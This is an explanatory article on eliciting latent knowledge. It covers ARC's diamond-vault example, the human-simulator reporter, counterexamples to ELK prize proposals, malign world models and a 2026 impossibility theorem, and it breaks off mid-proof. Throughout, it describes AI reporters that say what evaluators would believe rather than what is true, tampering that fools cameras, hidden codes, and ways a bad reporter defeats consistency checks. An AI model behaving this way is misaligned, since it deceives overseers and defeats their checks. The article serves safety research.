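# Dishonest reporters and malign world models in eliciting latent knowledge

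## The predictor, the reporter and two ways to get a false answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, posed the problem under that name in December 2021. The knowledge is "latent" because it is in the model's internal computation and may not appear in its output.

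A model can give a false answer in two ways. It may have an accurate picture of the situation, but the part that answers questions misreports it. Or the picture may be wrong, so that even an accurate report of it is false. ARC's report dealt mainly with misreporting.

### A model that predicts and a part that answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an automated vault that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many actuators, but its owner does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief.

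An AI system operates them instead. Its main component, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. Engineers can train it without human judgments, because the camera later records what happened. People then judge how good samples of predicted footage look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A planner searches through many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage this model scores highest.

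The scores are based on the footage, so actions that swap the diamond for a convincing replica, or leave the camera showing a picture of an undisturbed room, score as well as actions that stop the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them against a system that searches over plans no person can follow.

Still, the predictor must compute more than it displays. If it correctly forecasts that the footage will keep showing a diamond after someone has tampered with the camera, its computation has to account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output branch (a "head") that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter only on situations simple enough that they are sure of the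 answer. They hope it will also answer correctly when they are not sure, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer a person would give after watching the footage.

Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what it means for a model such as a vault controller to "know" or "believe" something. One of their informal criteria is that some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact in question, and that the model predicts better because the feature tracks it. In this sense, a predictor has a belief about the diamond if part of its internal state varies with the diamond's location and its forecasts depend on that part. The criterion doesn't imply that the predictor is conscious.

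### Beliefs as weights on hypotheses

Most theoretical work on ELK treats such beliefs as probabilities, and a wait at a bus stop is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A hypothesis is a possible account of how things are that is specific enough to yield predictions. For example, a traveller who has lost track of the date might consider the hypothesis that buses are running on the weekday timetable, and the hypothesis that today is a public holiday and fewer buses are running.

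The prior is the weight each hypothesis has before the evidence comes in. Holidays are rare, so the traveller gives the weekday hypothesis 90% and the holiday hypothesis 10%.

The posterior is the weight each hypothesis has after the observation. To get it, the traveller multiplies each prior weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose a twenty-minute wait happens on 5% of weekdays and 60% of holidays. With priors of 90% for a weekday and 10% for a holiday, the products are 0.045 and 0.06, so the holiday hypothesis rises to about 57% after such a wait.

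A mixture of hypotheses makes a forecast by averaging the hypotheses' predictions according to their current weights. If the weekday timetable implies a 95% chance of a bus in the next ten minutes and the holiday timetable implies 30%, the mixture gives about 58% under the traveller's current weights. A hypothesis that predicts well gains weight, so it has more influence on the next forecast.

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that point to it. "Holiday" points to "long gaps between buses" and to "shops shut", so seeing a shuttered shop makes a holiday more likely and therefore an early bus less likely. The variable "holiday" is latent, meaning that the traveller infers it without observing it directly.

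Christiano and colleagues assume, as a test case, that the vault's predictor works by inference in one very large Bayes net. It fixes the variables for the footage so far and the planned actions, then computes probabilities for everything else, from the position of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. It uses these probabilities to predict the remaining footage. They acknowledge that any real model would be far more complicated, but argue that a method that fails in this simple case does not solve the problem.

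One of their appendices shows how evidence changes such beliefs. Its example world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and the observer sees only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid. The predictor starts with a prior over whole histories of the grid, eliminates every history that conflicts with the observed counts, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

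A predictor can forecast its camera footage perfectly and still be badly wrong about the room, because observations don't change the relative weights of two histories that would both produce them. Suppose the prior made "a replica sits on the pedestal" a tenth as likely as "the real diamond sits there". If the footage would look the same either way, the ratio is still one to ten after a million frames.

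### Two questions to ask of an answer

Are the predictor's beliefs sound? And does the reporter state them faithfully?

The division is older than the ELK report. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated three properties that everyday talk of "honest AI" runs together. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. In their notation these are three implications:

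- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

Honesty and freedom from delusion together yield truthfulness, since the implications chain. Remove either link and nothing guarantees a true statement.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state honesty more exactly. They distinguish the true causal model of an environment from the agent's own model of it, here labelled A. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, for every rival value y′,

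P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes).

An honest answer is the agent's best guess given its own beliefs. The inequality puts no condition on A, so an agent with an absurd model of the world can satisfy it on every question.

Sound beliefs are those that fit the world as closely as the available evidence allows, and some of them will still be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. They report an offside and he relies on them and calls it, but this time they are wrong. His call is false, yet he reported his belief, and no one in his position could have formed a better one.

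Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a replica, the footage looks normal, and the predictor receives enough evidence to reveal the theft. The owner asks whether the diamond is safe.

| Predictor's beliefs | Reporter | What the owner hears |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | "No, it is gone." This is true. |
| Sound | Unfaithful | "Yes, it is safe," although the predictor's internal state registers the theft. |
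| Unsound | Faithful | "Yes, it is safe," which is exactly what the predictor believes. |
| Unsound | Unfaithful | Whatever the reporter's own rule produces: "safe" again if it imitates a viewer of the footage, or "gone" by luck. |

A reporter is dishonest if its answers do not match the world model of an accurate predictor, whether or not any part of the reporter aims to deceive. The owner cannot tell this case from an honest reporter attached to a predictor whose world model is wrong, because both give the same reassuring answer. Asking more questions about the diamond will not distinguish the two unless the owner has an independent way to check the answers.

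Where the facts are checkable, researchers can measure belief and statement separately. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked language models about a fact several times in neutral terms and counted a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then asked about the same fact in a prompt that gave the model a reason to misstate it. They measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the statement under pressure with the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

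Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't describe current models, but the result is good evidence that the two properties can vary independently. The method has a limit that matters for ELK. It treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, so a model that gave the same false answer to neutral and loaded questions would be scored as honest but ill-informed, even if it knew the truth.

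### Mistaken beliefs and malign ones

Friedl and colleagues describe another referee, whose linesmen never err. He is convinced that they have taken bribes, so he discounts their reports and disallows a good goal. He too is honest, since he calls the game as he believes it to be. His belief is unsound for the ordinary reason that he has a poor model of his situation, and better information about his linesmen would improve that model.

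Now suppose the referee got his false belief about the bribe from a supporter of one of the teams, who mentions it only before matches where a distrustful referee would help that team. On other Saturdays the supporter passes on accurate gossip, and the referee has learned to rely on him. The referee's false belief is the same as before, but the supporter has now chosen when the referee will hold it.

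A malign world model is a predictor whose beliefs come partly from components or hypotheses that something has selected to mislead its users. (ARC does not use the term.) Its errors come where they do the most harm, whereas a merely mistaken predictor errs where it had too little data or capacity, regardless of who would suffer.

A good track record is weaker evidence when the errors are deliberate. Suppose a predictor gets one question in a thousand wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the stakes, the chance that it gets the question about the theft wrong is roughly one in a thousand. If something has chosen where the errors fall, that chance could be close to one, even with the same overall error rate. Testing on checkable questions does little to expose this, because a hypothesis loses weight when it is caught in a false prediction, so one that aims to mislead later has reason to predict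 well until then.

The contrast is less clear in practice. Ordinary mistakes also cluster in unfamiliar situations, and a planner that searches for good-looking forecasts will tend to find the cases where the predictor is too optimistic. A mistaken predictor can do concentrated damage too. But engineers can expect to reduce such errors in the usual way, by checking the plans that the search favours and training on the results.

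Evans and colleagues describe how training could make a system's beliefs malign. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for asserting some falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer could also cause this on purpose and deploy the system where its delusions would mislead users most and hinder the system least. Malign beliefs could instead come from the prior. Theorists have argued that a sufficiently broad set of hypotheses would include some containing simulated agents who predict well so that their hypotheses gain weight, then exploit the resulting influence.

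*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, draws a related distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that issues predictions to influence events. A malign world model does the second, even if its reporter is flawless. It also does not fit the earlier classification in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where a model states incorrect beliefs, and dishonesty, where it does not convey the beliefs it has. A malign world model's beliefs are incorrect, but not necessarily because it lacks capability, and a more capable predictor would not necessarily be safer.

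### Why repairing one part leaves the other broken

Even a perfect reporter can give false answers if the predictor's beliefs are corrupted. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false, so the company has lied even though she has not. The comparison also shows that "the predictor's beliefs" can be ambiguous. If one component models the theft correctly but gives the rest of the predictor a false account, the system contains the knowledge, and whether the reporter has failed depends on whose beliefs it was supposed to report.

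Commenters on ARC's announcement of its report discussed a similar point. One raised a case in which someone has wired the camera to a box that simulates exactly what a person would expect to see. Another argued that if the predictor's internal model treats this state just like the untampered one, it has no latent knowledge of the difference at that point for a reporter to elicit. The reply was that the model does know, because it reasoned about the tampering to predict how the vault would get into that state. That seems right for a predictor that followed the tampering as it happened, but it doesn't help with one whose beliefs were already false at the time.

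A sound predictor does not make its reporter honest. Training reduces the predictor's errors about footage, and that objective does not depend on how the reporter, a separate branch, turns internal states into sentences. A better predictor can even make honest reporting harder to secure, because it supports plans that people understand less well. People can then reliably correct the reporter on a smaller share of the questions worth asking.

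Work on ELK has mostly focused on the reporter. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which assumes that the AI's model is worth mapping. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) still explains ELK by contrasting a reporter that conveys what the model internally represents with one that gives the conclusion a human judge would reach from limited evidence. This contrast assumes that what the model represents is true.

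## The diamond vault: a reporter that says what people would believe

In ARC's SmartVault example, only the reporter fails. The predictor does sound inference in its own Bayes net, so when the owner hears that the diamond is safe but it isn't, the error is in how the reporter turned the predictor's probabilities into an answer.

The people who label the reporter's training data also reason in a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables. One might be "where the diamond is", with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such variable, and might instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter has to get from the predictor's variables to the people's, and it can do this in two quite different ways.

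### Two ways to compute an answer

Suppose the owner asks whether the diamond is still in the vault. The reporter that ARC wants, the direct translator, starts from the predictor's probabilities over its own variables. It uses the predictor's variables to compute the value of each human variable that matters to the question. To find where the diamond is, it searches the points in space for the one that contains the diamond, looks up which human category that point falls in, and answers from the result.

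The human simulator takes the footage so far, the planned actions and the predicted remainder of the footage from the predictor, and ignores everything else the predictor has computed about the room. It works out what a person would conclude about every variable in the human net from that footage and those actions, and answers accordingly.

The Game of Life version of the problem makes both procedures exact. People in that world explain their block counts with a short list of objects, each with a typical size and way of moving. One of these objects has five cells and moves diagonally. Suppose someone asks for the probability that this object will be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator takes the grid histories that the predictor has not ruled out and adds up the weights of those in which the object's exact pattern of cells appears there and then. The human simulator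 reduces each history to its block counts, works out the probability a person would give to the object being there given those counts, and averages these probabilities with the same weights.

During training, a weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. The table shows how the two reporters would answer in two training cases and in one case that people cannot label.

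| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond on its pedestal | Safe | Safe |
| Someone takes it and props a photograph in front of the lens | The edges of a photograph | Gone | Gone |
| A plan too complicated for people to follow swaps it for a replica | A diamond on its pedestal | Gone | Safe |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data. Both reporters get them right, so the data doesn't favour either. They differ on the third row, and the planner will tend to look for cases like that one. If plans are scored using the human simulator's answers, adding the reporter doesn't help the owner.

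Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because a human simulator copies them and a direct translator is marked wrong for not copying them. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave this aside because they see several ways to reduce it. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, or use another AI to point out how a label might be wrong. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples could also tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would tie, and which one emerges would depend on the kinds of solution that training happens to find first. Astral Codex Ten's plain-language account, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, likens this to a coin flip. Friedl and colleagues took up the same difficulty formally in 2026.

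The human simulator doesn't need a goal, an interest in the diamond, or an intent to deceive. It computes what a labeller would write, and since labellers wrote the training data, it has in a sense learned its task rather literally. The owner wants to know whether the camera shows what is in the room. That depends on the camera and the room, so people can ask about it without first deciding whether an AI system can lie.

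The example depends on the predictor keeping track of the diamond. *Is ELK enough?*, an essay responding to ARC's problem, contains an objection about plans that put the system "into the matrix", meaning tampering that lasts for the rest of the plan. A competent predictor might stop tracking the diamond at that point, since its position would no longer affect the footage. Even a direct translator would then answer "yes, it is in the vault" whether or not someone went on to steal it, because, as with the camera wired to a simulator, the predictor would have no latent knowledge of the diamond's location to elicit.

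### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for solutions by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a method of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter.

The argument about the vault was one round between the builder and the breaker. The builder proposed to train on easy questions and hope that the reporter would generalise. The breaker supposed that the predictor and the labellers use different Bayes nets. The builder then described the reporter they wanted, the direct translator, and the breaker described a bad one that does equally well in training, the human simulator. The builder can still press for details until the breaker's story contradicts itself, or argue that training would favour the direct translator after all. If neither works, the builder needs a new method.

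To win a round, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives an unambiguously wrong answer. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a clear case, but someone replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original is still there. The builder's method may use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, because Christiano and colleagues expect that otherwise someone else would build the system without the safeguard.

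The breaker's scenario only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues chose this demanding standard because they fear that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could stop working, with little warning, soon after systems pass that level. Under this standard, a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on any model engineers are likely to build. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

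### Better labels

Since labellers can be fooled by footage, an obvious remedy is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows.

A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool others who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the example wrong, so the operator's label favours the direct translator.

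But a person could think of the operator's trick. The breaker can therefore propose a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, by doing the best inference it can in the human net and in effect checking all hundred vulnerabilities. Such a reporter would miss the operator's tampering only where the predictor had missed it too, and there the direct translator would also be wrong. Training again would not favor the direct translator. Later, the planner might find an attack that uses a fact about transistors unknown to people to corrupt memory under conditions that look harmless. The thorough observer would see nothing wrong, and the reporter would answer that the diamond was safe.

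If people lack the necessary concepts, AI assistants might help them learn some by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest. Better-informed operators could then devise harder traps and label them correctly. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does might well take more computation than training one that only predicts the fold. If the same is true of the vault, the available computation will run out before people have learned everything the predictor has, and a reporter that imitates these better-informed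 people will fail where the answer depends on what they haven't learned.

The builder's third idea is for people to use gradient descent themselves. A speculative method called imitative generalization searches for the change to the human net that lets people, with AI help, predict the footage best. This could close the gap between people's understanding and the predictor's. But the best-predicting net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", which would leave people with an excellent model of the world and no way to read the diamond's position from it.

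Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of the simulation we live in, along with a program that turns it into video. We could watch the simulation run, but we would still have to find which parts of the code correspond to chairs and people. The right match might be obvious once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to explain how people would recognise it for any net they might receive, but couldn't. They call this special case of ELK ontology identification. The predictor does inference in some model of the world, and the task is to find how that model corresponds to the human one.

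Better labels help by raising the standard that a human simulator has to meet, and in practice a high enough standard might be sufficient. But they only make the simulated person better informed, without making the reporter use the predictor's beliefs about the diamond.

### Penalties on the reporter

Two reporters that give the same answers in training may still compute them differently. A builder can add a penalty, called a regularizer, on some feature of that computation so that training settles on the reporter with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues discuss five such penalties.

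**Complexity.** A human simulator can be simpler than a direct translator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including how its concepts relate to each other, but that model has a fixed size. The translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, and these definitions may grow with the predictor. In the Game of Life, the translator has to store the full pattern of cells for every object that people talk about. As the objects get larger, the list of patterns grows in proportion to their size, while the rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so beyond some size the human simulator is simpler.

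**Computation time.** To answer a question, a human simulator has to do inference in the human net, whereas a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The same objection applies if the predictor is large enough, because with ten trillion variables, almost any question might require looking at a great many of them. But the translator's saving might also grow with the predictor, because it reuses more inference. So the breaker must further assume that the inference problems in the training data are easy for the human simulator. Some inference is too hard for any reporter, such as deducing the contents of an encrypted message, but problems like that don't help tell the two apart. Christiano and colleagues thought a cleverly chosen dataset might still give the translator a lasting advantage, but they left the question open.

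The predictor forecasts the footage last, after it has worked out what will happen in the room. A reporter that reads this forecast looks suspicious, so a builder might penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads. If a thief hides the theft with a fake screen that later rips, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft occurs, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will be visible.

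Suppose instead that the thief first tampers with the camera, so well that nobody will ever notice, and will steal the diamond only if he can do it unseen. Once he has tampered, it is settled that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. Now consider a reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either what the owner will believe or whether the diamond will be safe. It will finish earlier than an honest reporter, and it will answer "safe".

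A direct translator works with only one particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. A builder could therefore penalise a reporter for the number of predictors it fits. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and making one random spot check against it before each answer. It would simulate a person if the check passed and give nonsense if it failed, so it would fit only one predictor. The description would take few parameters if the predictor were something like a physics simulation, with a huge number of atoms but only a few laws.

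A human simulator's answers may each look plausible but be inconsistent across inputs. For example, two situations might have nearly identical actions and footage, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people could have spotted it can be identified as a human simulator.

A result in complexity theory suggests that consistency is hard to fake. A questioner can verify far more by interrogating two witnesses who cannot talk to each other than by interrogating one, because each has to stay consistent with the other without knowing what the other has heard. If the training process picks situations at random and compares the answers, a bad reporter may have to allow for a vast number of possible comparisons, and honest translation could be the easiest way to stay consistent. Christiano and colleagues worked through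 a numerical example of one such check.

### Strange correlations

A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across the plans being considered, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him, and the actions have a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing appears to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2% of the time.

Some plans have an innocuous-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which is in fact a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor's model includes this mechanism, and the human model doesn't:

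- P_AI(tampering | X) = 49%
- P_H(tampering | X) = 1%

Given X, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe (49% from tampering plus 1% from successful defence). People expect about 2%.

Given X, the predicted footage shows a safe diamond in half the cases. A person who sees this has two explanations, tampering and a successful defence, and considers them equally likely because each had a 1% chance beforehand. So the human simulator gives each a probability of 50% × 50% = 25%. It hardly ever gives both explanations together, because one is enough to account for the footage. The direct translator instead reports the predictor's own probabilities.

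| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The figures for "both" come from Christiano and colleagues. For the human simulator, the rule that gives 25% in the other columns would give about 0.25% here, but the argument doesn't depend on this because either figure is far below 6%. In the human simulator's answers, tampering and safety are almost mutually exclusive. Nothing in the vault would explain this pattern, which comes from a person reasoning backwards from the footage.

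A builder can penalise that pattern. For each group of plans, the training procedure collects the reporter's yes-or-no answers on whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. The answers show whether, given X, the diamond looks safe more or less often than people expect, which determines the direction of correlation to penalise. In a real vault, tampering and the diamond being safe wouldn't be exactly independent. For example, the vault might have the resources to tamper or to protect the diamond, but not both. But when the diamond looks safe more often than people expect, the human simulator's negative correlation will always be stronger than the translator's.

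A bad reporter could still pass the check. It would start from the human simulator's probabilities, find sets of properties where simulation produces a suspicious correlation, and shift the probabilities to cancel it without changing what they imply about the footage. In the vault, half the footage given X shows a theft, so the probability of neither tampering nor a safe diamond must be 50%. The reporter can match this by treating tampering and safety as independent and giving each a probability of about 29%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The probability of both is then about 9%, and the correlation disappears. But the reporter would still say the diamond is safe in 29% of cases, when the true figure is 1%. It could even overcorrect and score better on the check than an honest translator.

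The bad reporter has to determine in which direction people's expectations are wrong, and the simplest way is to run the whole predictor on several other plans with property X. That could take more computation than honest translation, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human net has size N and the predictor's net has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal most of the relevant human errors, and running it many times would take very little computation by comparison.

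Christiano and colleagues called their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and I think the numbers bear them out.

The intermediate model that the bad reporter needs is an extra assumption, and some other check might be harder to get around. They are more hopeful about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a related test of whether the footage still shows a diamond for the normal reason.

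### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, so the breaker would have to specify something new to defeat it. A prize did not imply that the proposal solved the problem. The top award of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed especially promising or took a new idea to break.

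By mid-January the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists a final count of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the top award. ARC found several of the ideas new, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted to underestimating how much the proposals would converge.

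The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI system, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. True answers about the room should carry more information about that state than answers that repeat what the footage suggests. The simplest way to defeat this is for the reporter to use a hidden code, passing on information through its choice of wording or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Proposals that this defeated received only an honourable mention. Better ones removed the choice of wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat these, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts that the observations don't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The observations often don't settle whether someone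 has tampered with the camera either.

Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera in a series of thefts, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it happening. The human simulator's answer then flips from "gone" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays "gone". But it is hard to measure how slight a change is. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the predictor slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

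Other entrants proposed limiting how much of the predictor's state the reporter could read, or compressing that state until nobody could reconstruct the footage from it. ARC answered the first proposal with much the same counterexample it had used against the penalty on late results, because predicting what the owner will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what is true. ARC argued that a human simulator could in principle produce the best compressed version, but it wasn't sure that this was computationally feasible and acknowledged that compression made a bad reporter's job harder.

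Abram Demski's entry uses the reporter to edit the predictor. The trainer changes the predictor's state just enough to alter one of the reporter's answers, reruns the later computation, and asks people whether the other answers still make sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor for signs of editing. If it finds any, it treats the edit as a coded instruction and simulates what a person would say if the altered answer were true.

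Some proposals used several reporters. Christiano and colleagues had already recommended, as a practical precaution, training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that imitates a person is unlikely to raise an alarm that the person would not have raised. Some entrants instead selected reporters that agreed with each other, but human simulators also agree with each other.

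The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes two further hopes, that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering and that covert tampering would resemble tampering people can see. The contest's rules excluded both. Entrants had to assume that after some kinds of tampering there might be no further action that would reveal anything wrong, and that the steps leading to such tampering might not resemble, in terms people could understand, the steps of detectable tampering.

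A few strategies changed the predictor as well as the reporter. One would have trained the predictor to represent the world more continuously, so that Marks's test would work. Another would have trained a series of gradually more powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, in the hope that an initially honest reporter would need only small updates to stay honest. ARC objected that a predictor might at some point learn an entirely new way of predicting, and that adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler than extending the honest translation.

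Another proposal was for the predictor to hand some of its work to an AI that reasons in the human net, which would seem to require an honest description of the situation. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes an imaginary room with a computer in the corner, running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The AI does the calculation from a description that has almost nothing to do with the real room.

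All of these changes to the predictor were meant to make honest translation easier. None of the strategies in the Alignment Research Center's summary, which covers about 90% of the submissions, would test whether the predictor's beliefs were true. The contest did not require this, since its rules described a predictor whose net accurately reflects features of reality that the human net lacks. The rules also advised entrants not to worry about a predictor that had learned something more complicated than inference, such as an optimizer of its own.

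## The 2026 impossibility theorem on training for honest answers

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem that formalises the human simulator, which ARC had described informally. In their summary, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The formal version adds a premise about the training algorithm, and what the theorem rules out depends heavily on that premise.

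### Questions and answers in a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with two special kinds of node. A decision node stands for something an agent chooses, and a utility node stands for the score the choice earns. The remaining variables are chance nodes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. A student's high school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grade. The predictor chooses a predicted grade and scores well if it is close to the real one. An arrow from a variable into the decision node means the agent can see that variable when it chooses. The predictor can see the high school but not the real grade, so there is an arrow only from the high school.

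The diagram does not specify how the agent chooses. A policy specifies this with a rule that maps what the agent sees to what it does. The agent's regret is the expected score it loses by not following the best possible policy.

In ELK the decision is an answer to a question about some variable Y. Friedl and colleagues also consider changes to the environment, such as thieves becoming more common or a camera working differently. They call each version of the environment a distribution. They define an agent by the policy it would follow under each distribution, including those that never come up in training.

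A variable is observable if the developers can measure it during training, and latent if they can't. The agent may still be able to work out latent variables. A training strategy consists of a scoring rule that uses only observable variables and an algorithm that collects data on the agent's behaviour and retrains the agent. The strategy solves ELK if it produces a capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about latent variables.

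### Beliefs and best guesses

Friedl and colleagues draw one diagram for the true environment and another for the agent's model of it. As before, an honest answer is the agent's best guess according to its own model.

For simplicity, the theorem assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes and that the two diagrams contain the same variables. The second assumption sets aside ontology identification, which ARC considered central. The theorem therefore describes an obstacle that remains even when people and the agent model the world with the same variables.

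If honesty means giving one's best guess, an agent that is 51% sure the diamond is safe and one that is 99% sure would both honestly answer "safe", although the owner would want to know the difference. Friedl and colleagues considered defining honesty in terms of stated probabilities, but chose the best guess because current language models mostly make plain assertions.

An existing theory describes how to pay forecasters so that they do best by stating their real probabilities. It takes a forecaster's goals as given and designs the payment. In ELK, the developers try to shape the agent's goals, because they want it to keep answering honestly after training, when nobody is scoring its answers.

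### When rewarding true answers is enough

Developers can't usually see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues show that this often gives the right incentive. Suppose a referee trusts his linesmen and is paid for each call that an infallible video review confirms after the match. He can do no better than to call what he thinks most likely, so rewarding true calls also rewards honest ones. Random mistakes by the reviewer may not change this. But if the mistakes follow a pattern that the referee can learn, he earns more by matching the pattern than by calling what he thinks happened.

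Their main positive result concerns agents that are capable under a very wide range of conditions. It uses a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that if an agent keeps its regret low under every "local" shift, meaning any change to a variable made without regard to the other variables, and under random mixtures of such shifts, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's causal model. The proof varies the proportions in a mixture of shifts until the agent's best decision flips, then calculates the model's probabilities from the proportions at which it flips. If the agent has a small regret δ, the reconstructed probabilities are off by an amount roughly proportional to δ.

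Friedl and colleagues treat that reconstruction as the agent's own model and suppose that the agent sees enough to settle the question, so that the true model would give probability 1 to the correct value of Y. Errors proportional to δ in the parts of the model add up to an error proportional to δ in the answer, say Cδ, so the agent gives the correct value a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below one half, the correct value must be the agent's best guess, and the honest policies are therefore exactly the truthful ones. If C were 10, for example, a regret δ below 0.05 would be enough.

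The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned exceptions, and requires that the agent's answer not affect anything else its score depends on. Friedl and colleagues cite later work that partly relaxes this requirement. More importantly, Richens and Everitt take the agent's goal as fixed, so their result shows that a capable agent has accurate beliefs, but not that training gives it the intended goal.

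### The theorem and its proof

Two goals are ambiguous in training if they have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. For instance, giving true answers and agreeing with the evaluator are ambiguous goals if the evaluator is always right in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent does as well as possible on the training distributions, but on new ones does very badly at the training objective while remaining fully capable at some other goal.

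Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. It is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator could be a program or another AI system. Their impossibility theorem has three premises:

- The training score rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator never makes a mistake on the training distributions, but does on at least one other distribution.
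- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal on the training distributions. For all the developers know, it could output any of them.

The conclusion is that the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof has four steps:

1. Compare two goals. One rewards the most probable value of Y given what the agent sees, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator.
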